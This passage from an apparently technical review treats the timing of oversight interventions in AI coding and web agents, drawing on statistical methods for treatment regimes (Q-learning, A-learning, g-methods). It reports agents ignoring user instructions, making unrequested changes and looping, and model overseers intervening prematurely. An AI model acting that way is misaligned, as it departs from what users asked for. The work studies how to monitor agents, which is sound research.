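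That calculation is optimistic for two reasons. ReCoF is given the step at which the error happened, whereas a real overseer has to detect the error first and will raise some false alarms. The calculation also assumes that the flagged errors are as easy to fix as the others, but ReCoF, like any failure predictor, estimates the risk of failure, not the benefit of intervening.

### Do people agree on the right moment?

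Another approach is to train a trigger to fire where people would step in. This makes sense only if people roughly agree on when to do so. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three trained annotators the same written instructions and asked them to mark the same run, in which a coding agent took 56 actions while working on a bug in astropy, a software library for astronomy. For each action, the annotators could say that the agent should pause, reflect on alternatives or clarify what it didn't understand.

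The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action got flags from all three, and only six got flags from two. One pair of annotators flagged three of the same actions, and another pair had none in common. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.047.

These results come from three people annotating one run, so they can't establish how much overseers disagree in general. A handful of different flags would change them noticeably. The instructions were also hard to apply. One annotator first flagged 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again after a clearer briefing. The agent eventually fixed the bug without help, so the run didn't need rescuing, and the annotators may have disagreed partly because there was no right moment to intervene.

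People agree much better on the narrower question of whether a short stretch of a run calls for an intervention. Ji and colleagues showed annotators 200 such stretches and found high agreement, with a Cohen's kappa (a similar measure for pairs of annotators) between 0.82 and 0.89. The system had already flagged many of these stretches, which made problems easier to spot than in a long unmarked run. People may be able to agree that an agent is in trouble without agreeing on the exact step at which to interrupt it.

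Some of the disagreement may also reflect stable habits. Guo and colleagues sorted their 20 users into four groups: those who rarely intervened, those who intervened often and passed control back and forth, those who stepped in earlier and briefly, then handed the task back, and those who waited until late and usually finished the task themselves. They trained models to predict when a user would intervene, and users rated agents equipped with such a model 36.8% more useful. That is a good reason to fit the timing to the person, but it doesn't show that people intervene when it most improves the outcome.

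Modgil also compared four kinds of automatic trigger with the annotators' choices. One kind tracked a modelled level of "frustration", which rose when the agent ran into errors, and fired whenever the level was above a threshold. In five runs, triggers of this kind fired on 39% to 83% of actions. The level rose in the first part of each run and never came down, so the trigger kept firing. Modgil at first attributed this to the agents, which seemed not to recover from difficulty. According to a later correction, the cause was the frustration tracker, which had no way to register a recovery and whose built-in decay never ran. The firing rates are still valid, but they don't show whether agents recover.

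Language models that judged each action did little better. The smallest one never called for an intervention. A larger one flagged 6 actions as needing reflection on one attempt and 13 on another with the same setup.

A follow-up, *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026), repaired the decay so that frustration faded with a half-life of 150 seconds, then replayed 20 runs at different speeds. With a second or less between actions, the trigger still fired constantly. With a minute or more, it almost never fired. The agent loop that Modgil timed took about 1.5 seconds per action, which was still fast enough for a constant alarm in these runs. The same monitor could flood an overseer with alarms from a fast agent and miss nearly everything a slow one does. Measuring decay in actions instead of seconds removes this dependence on speed.

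A trigger that fires only at the moment the level crosses the threshold avoids the constant alarm. It fired at most three times per run at every speed. But none of the new triggers reproduced the annotators' timing. They matched moments that at least two annotators had chosen in 2 of 9 cases, and Modgil attributed both matches to chance. A better match would not have meant much, given how little the annotators agreed. Their opinions can't show whether a trigger fires at a good moment, because that depends on what the intervention does to the run.

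### Model overseers tend to step in early

A language model acting as overseer may tend to intervene rather than wait. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), models acted as teachers who had the correct solution to a problem and watched a student solve it. The student was a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose reasoning appeared 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait or send one message, which ended its turn.

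On 30 brain teasers, the researchers compared four models with 25 people in the same role:

| | Model teachers | Human teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened, all problems | 94% | 74% |
| Intervened, problems the student would have solved alone | 72% | 37% |
| Average share of the student's reasoning seen before intervening | 24% | 74% |

The second row is based on only six problems. But the models behaved similarly on a set of 1,500 problems in coding, mathematics and brain teasers, where they intervened 90% of the time, after seeing 18% of the reasoning on average.

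On coding problems, GPT-5.2 intervened every time, even when told to do so only if truly necessary. Its timing depended mainly on when it was first asked. It intervened after about 51 characters when the reasoning came in 50-character pieces, and after about 302 when the pieces were 300 characters long. A designer who wants such an overseer to wait may have to delay the first decision point.

Another 25 people and the same models saw the student's complete reasoning and were told whether the answer was right before deciding whether to intervene. In the larger set of problems, the models then intervened on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved alone. They also chose much later points in the reasoning. People's behaviour changed very little. So the models could be selective when told the outcome, but without that information they intervened before seeing how the attempt would end.

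Early help did good more often than harm in this experiment. Across the three subjects, 25.5% of the interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse. With hindsight, harmful interventions fell to 1.2%. But these teachers knew the solution and often gave most of it away, which an overseer of a working agent usually can't do. The student was also reasoning about a puzzle and took no actions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the habits of model overseers than about how early intervention affects agents. In the question-answering task described earlier, intervention did most of its damage in the first steps.

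Ji and colleagues' system normally checks whether something has gone wrong before it sends guidance to a working agent. When they removed that check and sent guidance at every scheduled point, the agent's average reward on WebShop, an online-shopping benchmark, fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 it scored without any help.

### Wink, a trigger in daily use

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger of this kind that Meta runs on the coding agents its own engineers use. It detects three problems: drifting from the user's instructions, either by ignoring them or by making changes that nobody requested; repeating the same action without progress; and repeatedly failing to call a tool correctly. In a sample of about 43,000 runs, the researchers' classifiers found at least one of these problems in 29%.

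Wink checks the run at fixed intervals, every five steps in one of the tests. The agent keeps working during the check, so engineers don't have to wait for it. If a language model finds a problem, Wink immediately adds a short instruction to the conversation, visible to the agent but not to the engineer. The instruction might tell the agent to stop rereading a file, or give it the right command.

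Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 90.9% of runs with one intervention and 79.1% of runs with several. A language model judged whether the problem had disappeared in the 15 steps after the reminder. The study didn't compare these runs with similar runs that got no reminder, so the figures don't show how many recoveries Wink caused. Many of the agents might have recovered anyway, since agents on other tasks repair a third to a half of their errors unaided.

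Two controlled tests found smaller effects. In the first, Wink monitored two random sets of runs but sent reminders in only one. It found a problem in 18.6% of checks without reminders and 15.1% with them, a relative reduction of about a fifth. The published p-value of 0.00003 overstates the certainty, because the calculation assumes the 8,032 checks were independent, although they came from only 1,470 runs.

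The second test split live traffic in half for 15 days. With Wink on, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, a relative reduction of 4.2%. Agents used 5.3% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per session, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. Running time fell by 4.3%, but that could be due to chance. These averages include sessions in which Wink never intervened, so the effect where it did intervene was probably larger. The test didn't measure whether the agents' code was correct, so we can't tell how many runs Wink rescued or disrupted.

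Ji and colleagues built their own version of Wink and tested it on four benchmarks, with the small Qwen3.5-9B as both agent and overseer. Wink raised the average reward on WebShop from 0.170 to 0.264 and slightly improved results on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. On a software repair benchmark, it solved 18% of tasks compared with 20% for the agent alone, a difference too small to interpret. On a set of 100 web tasks, average completion fell from 42% to 37%. Wink intervened in only six of these tasks, which the agent alone had almost finished. Average completion on those six fell by 84 points, enough to account for the whole decline.

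Wink's reminders also arrive after a short, unplanned delay because the check runs in the background. Nanda and colleagues noticed that some arrived after the agent had already recovered and were therefore redundant. Checking the newest steps again just before sending a reminder would catch many of these cases, but it would add another short delay.

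## How is the best sequence of interventions computed?

The value of an early intervention depends on what the overseer does later, so judging each intervention separately can lead to the wrong choice. *Backward induction* avoids this by starting with the last decision. The overseer works out the best choice there for every history that could lead to it, then evaluates the decision before it, assuming they will make that best choice afterwards.

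### An example with two checkpoints

Suppose an agent writes a plan and then carries it out. The overseer can review the plan, and can also review the work halfway through, when it is clear whether the run is on course. If nobody reviews the plan, 40% of runs are off course by the halfway point. A plan review cuts that to 20%. The chance of success then depends on the state of the run and on the second review (all these numbers are invented):

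| State at the halfway point | Success without a second review | Success with a second review |
|---|---|---|
| On course | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Off course | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Each review also carries a penalty of 0.05, so it has to raise the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points to be worthwhile. The example sets no limit on the total number of reviews across runs.

The calculation begins at the halfway point. If a run is on course, leaving it alone is worth 0.90 and reviewing it is worth 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, so the overseer should leave it alone. If it is off course, the values are 0.20 and 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the overseer should review it. Under this rule, a run that is on course is worth 0.90 and one that is off course is worth 0.55.

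These two values are all the overseer needs to decide about the plan:

- without a plan review, 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.76;
- with a plan review, 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.78.

The best rule is therefore to review the plan, and to review again only if the run is off course. The overseer has three yes-or-no choices (whether to review the plan, a run that is on course, and a run that is off course), so there are eight possible rules. Backward induction finds the best one with three comparisons.

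The plan review adds only 0.02 because the second review would have rescued many of the same runs. Its value changes with what the overseer does at the halfway point:

| At the halfway point, the overseer | Value without a plan review | Value with a plan review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| never reviews | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| reviews only if the run is off course | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| always reviews | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

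Each number in the last column is a *blip effect*, the change in the expected final outcome from intervening at one decision point, given the history and a stated rule for all later points. Testing the plan review in an experiment with no later reviews would give an effect of 0.09, more than four times the effect when the overseer follows the best rule afterward.

That difference can change the decision. If each review subtracts 0.08 from a run's value, a run that is off course is worth 0.52 after the second review. Skipping the plan review is then worth 0.748 and doing it is worth 0.744, so the overseer should wait until the halfway point. Without a second review, the plan review would still add a net 0.06.

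### The Q-function

Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2012), in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, set out the same calculation for any number of decision points. They use *Q-functions*, where Q stands for quality. A Q-function gives the expected final outcome of one choice at one decision point, given the history, if the overseer chooses optimally from then on. For two decision points,

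Q₂(H₂, a₂) = E[Y | H₂, A₂ = a₂]

V₂(H₂) = the larger of Q₂(H₂, 0) and Q₂(H₂, 1)

Q₁(H₁, a₁) = E[V₂(H₂) | H₁, A₁ = a₁].

Y is the final outcome minus a penalty for any reviews. V₂ is the *value function*, the expected outcome from a given history onwards if the overseer makes the best choice. At each decision point, the overseer picks the option with the larger Q. In the example, Q₁ is 0.76 without a plan review and 0.78 with one. With more decision points, the same step repeats, so the value function at each point becomes the outcome to predict at the previous point.

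The resulting rule covers every history, including those with a poor earlier decision. Schulte and colleagues show that a clinician can therefore apply the rule to a patient who arrives in the middle of treatment, provided the history records everything that influenced both the earlier treatments and the later outcomes. An overseer who takes over a run halfway could likewise use the second part of the rule.

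### Estimating the Q-functions from data

In practice nobody knows the probabilities in advance. *Q-learning* estimates the Q-functions from records of past runs or patients, again starting with the last decision.

Suppose the overseer has records of 2,000 runs in which a coin flip decided each review. If the results match the probabilities above exactly, 600 of the 1,000 runs without a plan review were on course at the halfway point, and so were 800 of the 1,000 with one. The analysis has three steps:

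1. Compare runs with and without the second review, separately for those on course and those off course. This gives the best choice in each state.
2. Replace each run's actual outcome with its predicted value under that best choice. Every run that was on course gets 0.90 and every run that was off course gets 0.55, whether or not it succeeded, minus 0.05 if the overseer reviewed the plan.
3. Average these new outcomes separately for runs with and without a plan review. The averages are 0.78 and 0.76.

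Without the second step, the estimated benefit of a plan review would be more than twice the correct figure. Averaging the actual outcomes, net of costs, gives 0.705 with a plan review and 0.66 without one, a difference of 0.045. This is too high because a coin flip decided the second review in these data, whereas the overseer will use the best rule.

When the history contains more than one yes-or-no fact, researchers usually replace the averages with regressions. Let L₁ be something known at the start, such as the length of the task, and let L₂ be something observed before the second decision. A typical linear model for the last decision is

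Q₂ = β₂₀ + β₂₁L₁ + β₂₂A₁ + β₂₃L₂ + A₂(ψ₂₀ + ψ₂₁L₁ + ψ₂₂A₁ + ψ₂₃L₂).

The β terms predict the outcome without the second intervention, and the bracket predicts how much that intervention would change it. The overseer should intervene if the bracket is positive. The new outcome for each run, or *pseudo-outcome*, is the sum of the β terms, plus the bracket if it is positive. A second regression then predicts the pseudo-outcome from what was known at the first decision:

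Q₁ = β₁₀ + β₁₁L₁ + A₁(ψ₁₀ + ψ₁₁L₁).

The example has no L₁, and L₂ equals 1 if the run is off course. The two regressions are Q₂ = 0.90 − 0.05A₁ − 0.70L₂ + A₂(−0.10 + 0.45L₂) and Q₁ = 0.76 + 0.02A₁.

Fitting only the first of these regressions and reading both effects from it would make the plan review look like a pure loss, with a coefficient of −0.05. The review's whole benefit comes from keeping runs on course, and that regression holds constant whether a run is on course. *Q-Learning* (Nahum-Shani, Qian and colleagues, 2012) gives this as one of two reasons why a single regression is misleading.

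The other reason applies even if the intermediate state has no effect on the outcome. Suppose some tasks are harder than others, but nobody recorded the difference. A run that goes off course despite a plan review is then more likely to involve a hard task than one that goes off course without a review, so comparing the two makes the plan review look harmful. Nahum-Shani and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 500 people in which neither intervention affected the outcome. The average estimated effect of the first intervention was −0.10 with the single regression and about zero with Q-learning. Random assignment doesn't prevent this bias. *Adaptive Antiretroviral Therapy Adherence Interventions for Youth Living With HIV*, the protocol of a randomized trial, makes this point when explaining its choice of two regressions.

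### The connection with Watkins's Q-learning

The name Q-learning comes from computer science, where Watkins introduced it in 1989 as a way for a program to learn from experience. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. After each action it observes a reward r and the next state s′, and updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α controls the size of the update. This version has no discounting, so later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

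Murphy (2005), in *A Generalization Error for Q-Learning*, calls the version used in treatment research "batch" Q-learning because it processes the whole data set before producing any estimates. Murphy shows that updating the batch estimates after each patient's record, instead of at the end, leads to Watkins's rule. Both versions use the same target, which is the reward plus the best predicted value at the next step.

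Watkins's method normally assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future (the Markov assumption). The batch version fits a separate Q-function for each decision point and can use the full history, so it suits intervention rules for agents, which may depend on earlier events in the run.

### When the best immediate choice is the wrong one

A simpler approach is to choose the intervention with the best proximal outcome at each point. This works if the current choice doesn't affect later states or how well later interventions work. Otherwise it can miss *delayed effects*, which *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* defines as effects that appear some time after treatment.

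Consider two drugs for the same illness, again with invented numbers. Drug A brings 50% of patients into remission and drug B brings 45%, so A looks better. However, A has unpleasant side effects, and many patients for whom it fails refuse further treatment. A second drug therefore brings only 20% of them into remission, compared with 50% of the patients for whom B failed. The totals are:

- starting with A, 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 60%;
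- starting with B, 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.50 = 72.5%.

This problem arises in substance use treatment, which often takes place in several stages. *Developing adaptive interventions for adolescent substance use treatment settings* describes a plan to use Q-learning to choose the setting for each stage of young people's treatment. According to the protocol, picking the setting with the best short-term result at each stage would ignore any delayed benefits of earlier decisions.

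The plan review illustrates the opposite mistake, which is to keep an intervention only because its proximal outcome is impressive. The review halves the share of runs that are off course at the halfway point, whether the penalty for each review is 0.05 or 0.08. But at 0.08, the overseer does better without it.

### Trials that randomize more than once

Data for these methods usually come from a *sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*, or SMART. A SMART randomly assigns participants to a first treatment, then randomly assigns some or all of them again at later stages. According to *Time-varying SMART design and data analysis methods for evaluating adaptive intervention effects*, Murphy pioneered the design, building on work by Lavori and Dawson. Researchers have used it to study treatments for depression, schizophrenia and cancer. The 2,000 agent runs with two coin flips would be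 a SMART.

Random assignment at every stage avoids *confounding*, which occurs when whoever decided to intervene had reasons that also affect the outcome.

The second assignment often depends on how the first treatment went. *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* describes a weight-loss trial that starts everyone on a phone app, with or without coaching. Staff check progress after 2, 4 and 8 weeks. Participants who lose at least half a pound a week on average continue as before, and the others are randomly assigned either a modest or a vigorous addition to their treatment.

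Nahum-Shani and colleagues use a trial of 149 children aged 5 to 12 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as an example. At the start of the school year, the researchers randomly assigned each child to a low dose of medication or a mild behavioural programme. From the eighth week, they assessed the children monthly. They randomly assigned children who were not doing well enough either to more of the same treatment or to both treatments. The outcome was a rating of classroom performance from 1 to 5 after eight months.

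The analysis used 138 children, 81 of whom had reached the second stage. The first regression, on those 81, tested whether the best second step depended on how closely the child had followed the first treatment. Nahum-Shani and colleagues conclude that adding the other treatment was better than intensifying the first for children who had not followed it closely. For the rest, the results were inconclusive. The direction of the finding is somewhat uncertain because the article swaps the codes 1 and −1 for the two options between its methods and results sections.

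The second regression used actual outcomes for the 57 children who had done well, since they had no second decision, and pseudo-outcomes for the other 81. Among children who had not taken medication the year before, starting with the behavioural programme raised the predicted rating by 0.34 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.68. Among those who had taken it, neither option was clearly better.

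The wide interval is expected, because two first treatments, two second treatments and two levels of adherence divide the 81 children into eight groups of about ten. Similar trials on agents could be far larger, because a benchmark can supply thousands of runs.

### When the outcome model is wrong

Q-learning depends on accurate predictions of the outcome, and a linear model of the first decision is usually wrong even when the model of the last one is right. Because the pseudo-outcome uses the larger value, it includes the bracket in the second regression only when the bracket is positive. As the history changes, the bracket may pass from negative to positive, which creates a kink in the pseudo-outcome. Averaging over the possible values of L₂ turns the kink into a curve, which a straight line may fit badly. With more decision points, the error in each regression carries over to the regression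 for the previous decision.

*A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* describes one remedy, interactive Q-learning, which models the two parts of the pseudo-outcome separately. Linear models are usually adequate for the β terms. For the bracket, the analyst estimates its distribution and then calculates the average of its positive part. *Modified interactive Q-learning for attenuating the impact of model misspecification* (Zhang, Vock and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version for cases where the treatment helps some people more than others.

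*A-learning*, short for advantage learning, avoids modelling the full outcome. The overseer's decision depends only on whether intervening is better than not intervening, so it is enough to know the *contrast*

C(H) = Q(H, 1) − Q(H, 0).

This is the blip effect when the overseer follows the best rule afterwards. In the example, the effect at the halfway point is −0.10 for a run that is on course and 0.35 for one that is off course. The effect of the plan review is 0.02.

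To estimate the contrast, the analyst subtracts it from the outcome of every run that received the intervention. If the contrast is right, what remains should no longer depend on whether the run received one. For a single decision, the estimate solves

Σ λ(H)(A − π(H))(Y − A·C(H) − h(H)) = 0,

where the sum is over all runs. Here π(H) is the probability that a run with history H received the intervention, h(H) is a prediction of the outcome without it, and λ(H) is a weight. Among the runs that were off course in the example, those with a second review averaged 0.55 and those without averaged 0.20. Subtracting 0.35 makes the two groups equal, whatever h predicts.

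A-learning is *doubly robust*. Its estimate approaches the true value as the amount of data grows if the form of the contrast is right and either π or h is also right. In a SMART, the researchers set π, so they know it exactly.

The pseudo-outcome is also computed differently. The analyst keeps the actual outcome and adds whatever a wrong decision lost, instead of replacing the outcome with a prediction. For a run that was off course and received no second review, the pseudo-outcome would be 0 + 0.35 if the run failed and 1 + 0.35 if it succeeded. Since 20% of such runs succeed, the average is 0.55, which is the success rate expected with a second review.

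Schulte and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations with 200 patients and one decision. When all the models were right, Q-learning was more precise. A-learning's mean squared error was 6% larger for one of the contrast's two parameters and 174% larger for the other. But the resulting rules performed similarly, achieving 97% of the best possible average outcome with Q-learning and 95% with A-learning. When the outcome model was badly wrong, Q-learning's rule did about 10% worse than A-learning's. A-learning always had the right form for the contrast in these simulations, which a real analyst can't count on.

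In their lecture course *Precision Medicine* (2021), Kosorok, Freeman and Leete suggest A-learning when the best rule is likely to be simple. They note that Q-learning has the practical advantage of using regressions most analysts already know. The choice between them may not matter if a coin flip decides every intervention, since Schulte and colleagues show that some simple linear versions of both then give identical estimates.

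Another doubly robust approach is to choose directly among rules. Sakaguchi (2024), in *Robust Learning for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Observational Data*, first fixes a set of acceptable rules, such as short decision trees. Working backwards, the method estimates how well each rule would do at that stage and keeps the best. For a single decision, the estimated value of option a for one run is

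Q(H, a) + (Y − Q(H, a)) / P(a | H),

with the second term included only if the run actually received a. P(a | H) is the probability of receiving it. If the predictions are right, the second term averages to zero. If the probabilities are right, it corrects the errors in the predictions on average.

Sakaguchi applied the method to data from Project STAR, an American school experiment, to choose between a small class and a regular class with a teacher's aide for each child in kindergarten and again in first grade. The estimated rule, which used that child's results so far, led to better results than giving every child the same type of class.

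### When two choices are nearly equal

The kink also causes problems for confidence intervals. Suppose the second intervention makes no difference for some histories, so the true contrast is zero. Its estimate will be slightly positive in some data sets and slightly negative in others. Q-learning adds the positive estimates to the pseudo-outcome and drops the negative ones, so the pseudo-outcome is too high on average. If the estimate's error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.04, the average excess is about 0.016. The excess distorts the comparison at the first decision if an early intervention changes how often these histories arise.

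Analysts often compute confidence intervals with the *bootstrap*, which repeats the estimate on many random resamples of the data. Nahum-Shani and colleagues warn that it can perform poorly for the first decision, because small changes in the data can move an estimate from one side of the kink to the other. Their remedy is *soft-thresholding*, which shrinks the estimated contrast towards zero in each resample and sets it to exactly zero if it is small compared with its uncertainty. In simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues, the resulting intervals had the intended coverage in a wide variety of settings. d3c's *About this code*, from the University of Michigan, describes software that fits the regressions and calculates confidence intervals for data from a SMART.

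Near-ties are probably common in agents' runs, since reviewing a routine file search will rarely change the result. They matter little for the decision itself, because choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal options does little harm. But they are a problem for anyone who wants to know how certain the benefit of an earlier intervention is.

### Long histories

An agent may take dozens of actions, far more than the number of stages in a typical SMART. If a coin flip decides whether to intervene at each of twenty decision points, only about one run in a million follows any given sequence. In Murphy's analysis, the number of records needed to guarantee a given accuracy in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Regressions can need fewer records by assuming that similar histories call for similar decisions, but the resulting rule is only as reliable as that assumption.

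The history also gets longer with every action. An overseer can shorten it to a few facts, such as whether an earlier tool call returned an error, whether the proposed action can be undone and how many steps remain. Sakaguchi's method allows rules that use only part of the history, while the estimates used to choose those rules can still use all of it. However, the method can at most find the best rule based on those facts, so the rule may miss something important that the summary left out.

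More flexible models can use longer histories, but their recommendations are harder to understand. Schulte and colleagues suggest fitting a small decision tree to a complex model's predictions to see what drives them, and checking the tree against what experts already know.

However, a more flexible model doesn't necessarily produce a better rule. Murphy points out that Q-learning fits a model to predict the outcome as accurately as possible, which is a different goal from finding the rule with the best outcome. The predicted success rates can be wrong for every run and still lead to the right choice, as long as the better option has the higher prediction. When no available model fits well, the one with the smallest prediction error may rank the options less accurately than another model would.

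Restricting the possible rules reduces the problem much further. Sakaguchi's framework includes decisions about when to start a treatment that then continues to the end. An overseer faces a similar decision when the only intervention is to hand the task permanently from the agent to a person. With twenty decision points, there are about a million sequences of intervening and not intervening, but only 21 options for the handover, because it happens at one of the twenty points or not at all.

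## Why can records of past oversight mislead?

In the last example, a coin flip decided every review, but most real records come from overseers who intervened because a run looked bad. These records can make a helpful intervention look harmful, and collecting more of them doesn't correct the error. Medicine has the same problem because, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics*, treatment regimes are built from observational data such as health records much more often than from sequentially randomized trials.

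### Intervening on the runs that look worst

Suppose an overseer has records of 1,000 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones. Alone, the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. An intervention adds 10 points on hard tasks and nothing on easy ones, so intervening on every run would raise the overall success rate by 5 points. The overseer could usually tell which tasks were hard, and intervened on 80% of those runs but only 10% of the easy ones. The records then look like this:

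| | Success with an intervention | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Easy tasks | 45 of 50 (90%) | 405 of 450 (90%) |
| All tasks | 205 of 450 (45.6%) | 435 of 550 (79.1%) |

The success rate was 33.5 percentage points lower in runs with an intervention than in runs without one, although intervening did not lower the success rate on either hard or easy tasks. The gap arises because most of the runs with an intervention were on hard tasks, while most of the others were on easy ones.

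Medical researchers call this *confounding by indication*. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* explains that it occurs when the reason for prescribing a drug, such as the severity of a disease, is associated with the outcome.

Comparing hard runs with hard runs and easy runs with easy runs corrects the error. The difference is 10 points for hard runs and 0 for easy runs, which average to the correct 5. But this works only if the records show which tasks were hard, or whatever else the overseer was reacting to. A reporting guideline for drug research, *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, notes that some researchers consider this bias "intractable". Doctors choose a treatment partly by how they expect the patient to do, and the records don't show that expectation. A person who stops an agent because something seems wrong may also leave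 the reason unrecorded.

Adjusting for a rough measure of difficulty may not be enough. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated studies of intensive-care patients in which doctors gave a treatment more often to the sickest. In one set of simulations, the treatment cut the median patient's risk of death from 35% to 24%, a true odds ratio of 0.6. When doctors treated 85% of high-risk patients and 15% of low-risk ones, the unadjusted odds ratio was 1.6, so the treatment appeared to raise the risk of death.

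They then simulated a treatment with no effect on mortality and adjusted for each patient's risk using a score with an AUROC of 0.70. Nearly 90% of the simulated studies with 1,000 patients still found statistically significant harm. With 10,000 patients, false findings of harm became even more common, because a larger sample makes an estimate more precise but not less biased. A score with an AUROC of 0.76 generally prevented these errors, but large studies with strong confounding needed 0.85 in a population where most patients were clearly likely to live or die. To make a similar adjustment, an analyst of agent runs would need a failure critic like those described earlier, so a good critic may be more useful for adjusting records than for deciding when to intervene.

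### When the first intervention changes the reason for the second

Adjustment becomes harder when the overseer can intervene more than once. In the earlier example, a plan review cuts the share of runs that are off course at the halfway point from 40% to 20%, and the overseer can then review the work again.

Suppose again that a coin flip decided which of 2,000 runs got the plan review. This time, the overseer chose which runs got the second review, giving it to 80% of those that were off course and 10% of those that were on course. We want to know how much better it would be to do both reviews in every run than to do neither, ignoring the resources they use.

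| State at the halfway point | Success with both reviews | Success with neither |
|---|---|---|
| On course | 68 of 80 (85%) | 486 of 540 (90%) |
| Off course | 96 of 160 (60%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All runs | 164 of 240 (68%) | 502 of 620 (81%) |

In the raw comparison, the two reviews together appear to do 13 points of harm, because the overseer gave the second review mostly to runs that were in trouble. The obvious correction is to compare runs that were in the same state at the halfway point. This shows a loss of 5 points from the two reviews together for on-course runs and a gain of 40 for off-course runs. Since 70% of all runs were on course, the average is a gain of 8.5 points.

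The true gain is 18 points. Comparing runs in the same halfway state leaves out the main benefit of the plan review, which is that it keeps more runs on course. Ignoring the halfway state causes a different bias, because that state prompted the second review.

*An Introduction to G Methods* (Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, 2017) gives a medical example, a hypothetical study of a million people with HIV who can receive treatment at two times. Treating everyone both times would raise the average CD4 count by 50.0 cells/mm³ compared with never treating anyone. Directly comparing the people who were treated both times with those who were never treated gives a difference of 60.9, and a regression that adjusts for the amount of virus in the blood before the second treatment gives 42.6.

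### Robins's solution

Robins's *g-methods* use the halfway state to correct for the overseer's choice without holding it constant. The most direct of them, the *g-formula*, takes three steps:

1. Estimate how often each halfway state follows each choice about the plan. With a plan review, 80% of runs are on course; without one, 60% are.
2. Estimate the success rate in each state under each choice about the second review, as in the table.
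3. Average the success rates from step 2, using the shares from step 1 as weights.

With both reviews, the result is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.80. With neither, it is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.62. The difference is the correct 18 points.

*Inverse probability weighting* gives the same answer by weighting each run by 1 divided by the probability of the reviews it received. A run that was on course after a plan review had a 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 chance of receiving both reviews, so each of those 80 runs counts as 1/0.05 = 20 runs. An off-course run had a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance, so each of those 160 runs counts as 2.5. The weighted totals are 1,600 on course and 400 off course, which restores the 80–20 split that a plan review produces. The weighted success rate is again 80%.

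The third g-method, *g-estimation*, finds the blip effects by the same kind of subtraction as A-learning. Naimi and colleagues show that all three methods recover the true value of 50.0 in the HIV example.

Records of past oversight can be used to estimate the effect of an intervention only under three assumptions. One is *consistency*, which means that the recorded outcome is the one the same intervention would produce if the overseer chose it deliberately. This is doubtful when a log marks both a specific critique and a vague warning as "intervened", since the two can have very different effects.

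*Sequential exchangeability* means that, among runs with the same history, the choice to intervene is unrelated to how the runs would turn out under either choice. In symbols, the potential outcomes are independent of Aₜ given Hₜ at every decision point. This holds if the recorded history contains everything that influenced both the overseer's choice and the outcome, but no one can confirm this from the records alone.

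*Positivity* means that every choice the analyst wants to evaluate had some chance of occurring in every relevant history. If the overseer of the online shop reviewed every proposed cancellation, the analyst can't learn from the records what would happen without those reviews. Sakaguchi uses a weaker version that covers only the choices that some rule under consideration would make. If none of those rules would review a file search, the analyst doesn't need records of reviewed file searches.

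Decisions made by people and by software tend to violate different assumptions. A person's choices vary between similar runs, which helps with positivity, but the reasons for them often go unrecorded. An automatic trigger's inputs can all be logged, so exchangeability is easy to defend. But if the trigger fires whenever the predicted probability of failure exceeds 60%, few or no runs above 60% will go without an intervention. Sawarni and colleagues satisfy both assumptions by randomizing each intervention.

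### Judging one rule from another rule's records

Estimating how one intervention rule would perform from data collected under another is called *off-policy evaluation*. *Importance weighting*, a standard method, generalizes the calculation above. Let μ be the rule that produced the records and π the rule to evaluate. The weight of a run is

W = the product over all decision points of π(Aₜ | Hₜ) / μ(Aₜ | Hₜ),

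where each term is the probability of the choice actually made. The estimated value of π is the average of W × Y over all runs.

For example, the best rule earlier was to review the plan, and to review again only if the run was off course. In the new records, 720 on-course runs followed this rule and 648 of them succeeded. Another 160 off-course runs followed it and 96 succeeded. Each of the on-course runs has a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.9) = 2.22, and each of the off-course runs has a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5. Runs that didn't follow the rule have a weight of zero. The weighted successes add up to 1,440 + 240 = 1,680, or 84% of 2,000. Subtracting the average review cost of 0.06 gives 0.78, the same value as backward induction.

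The method fails for choices that the old rule never made in a given situation, and collecting more records under that rule will not help. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses the term "audit blind spots" for situations that the new rule would often produce but that rarely or never appear in the records.

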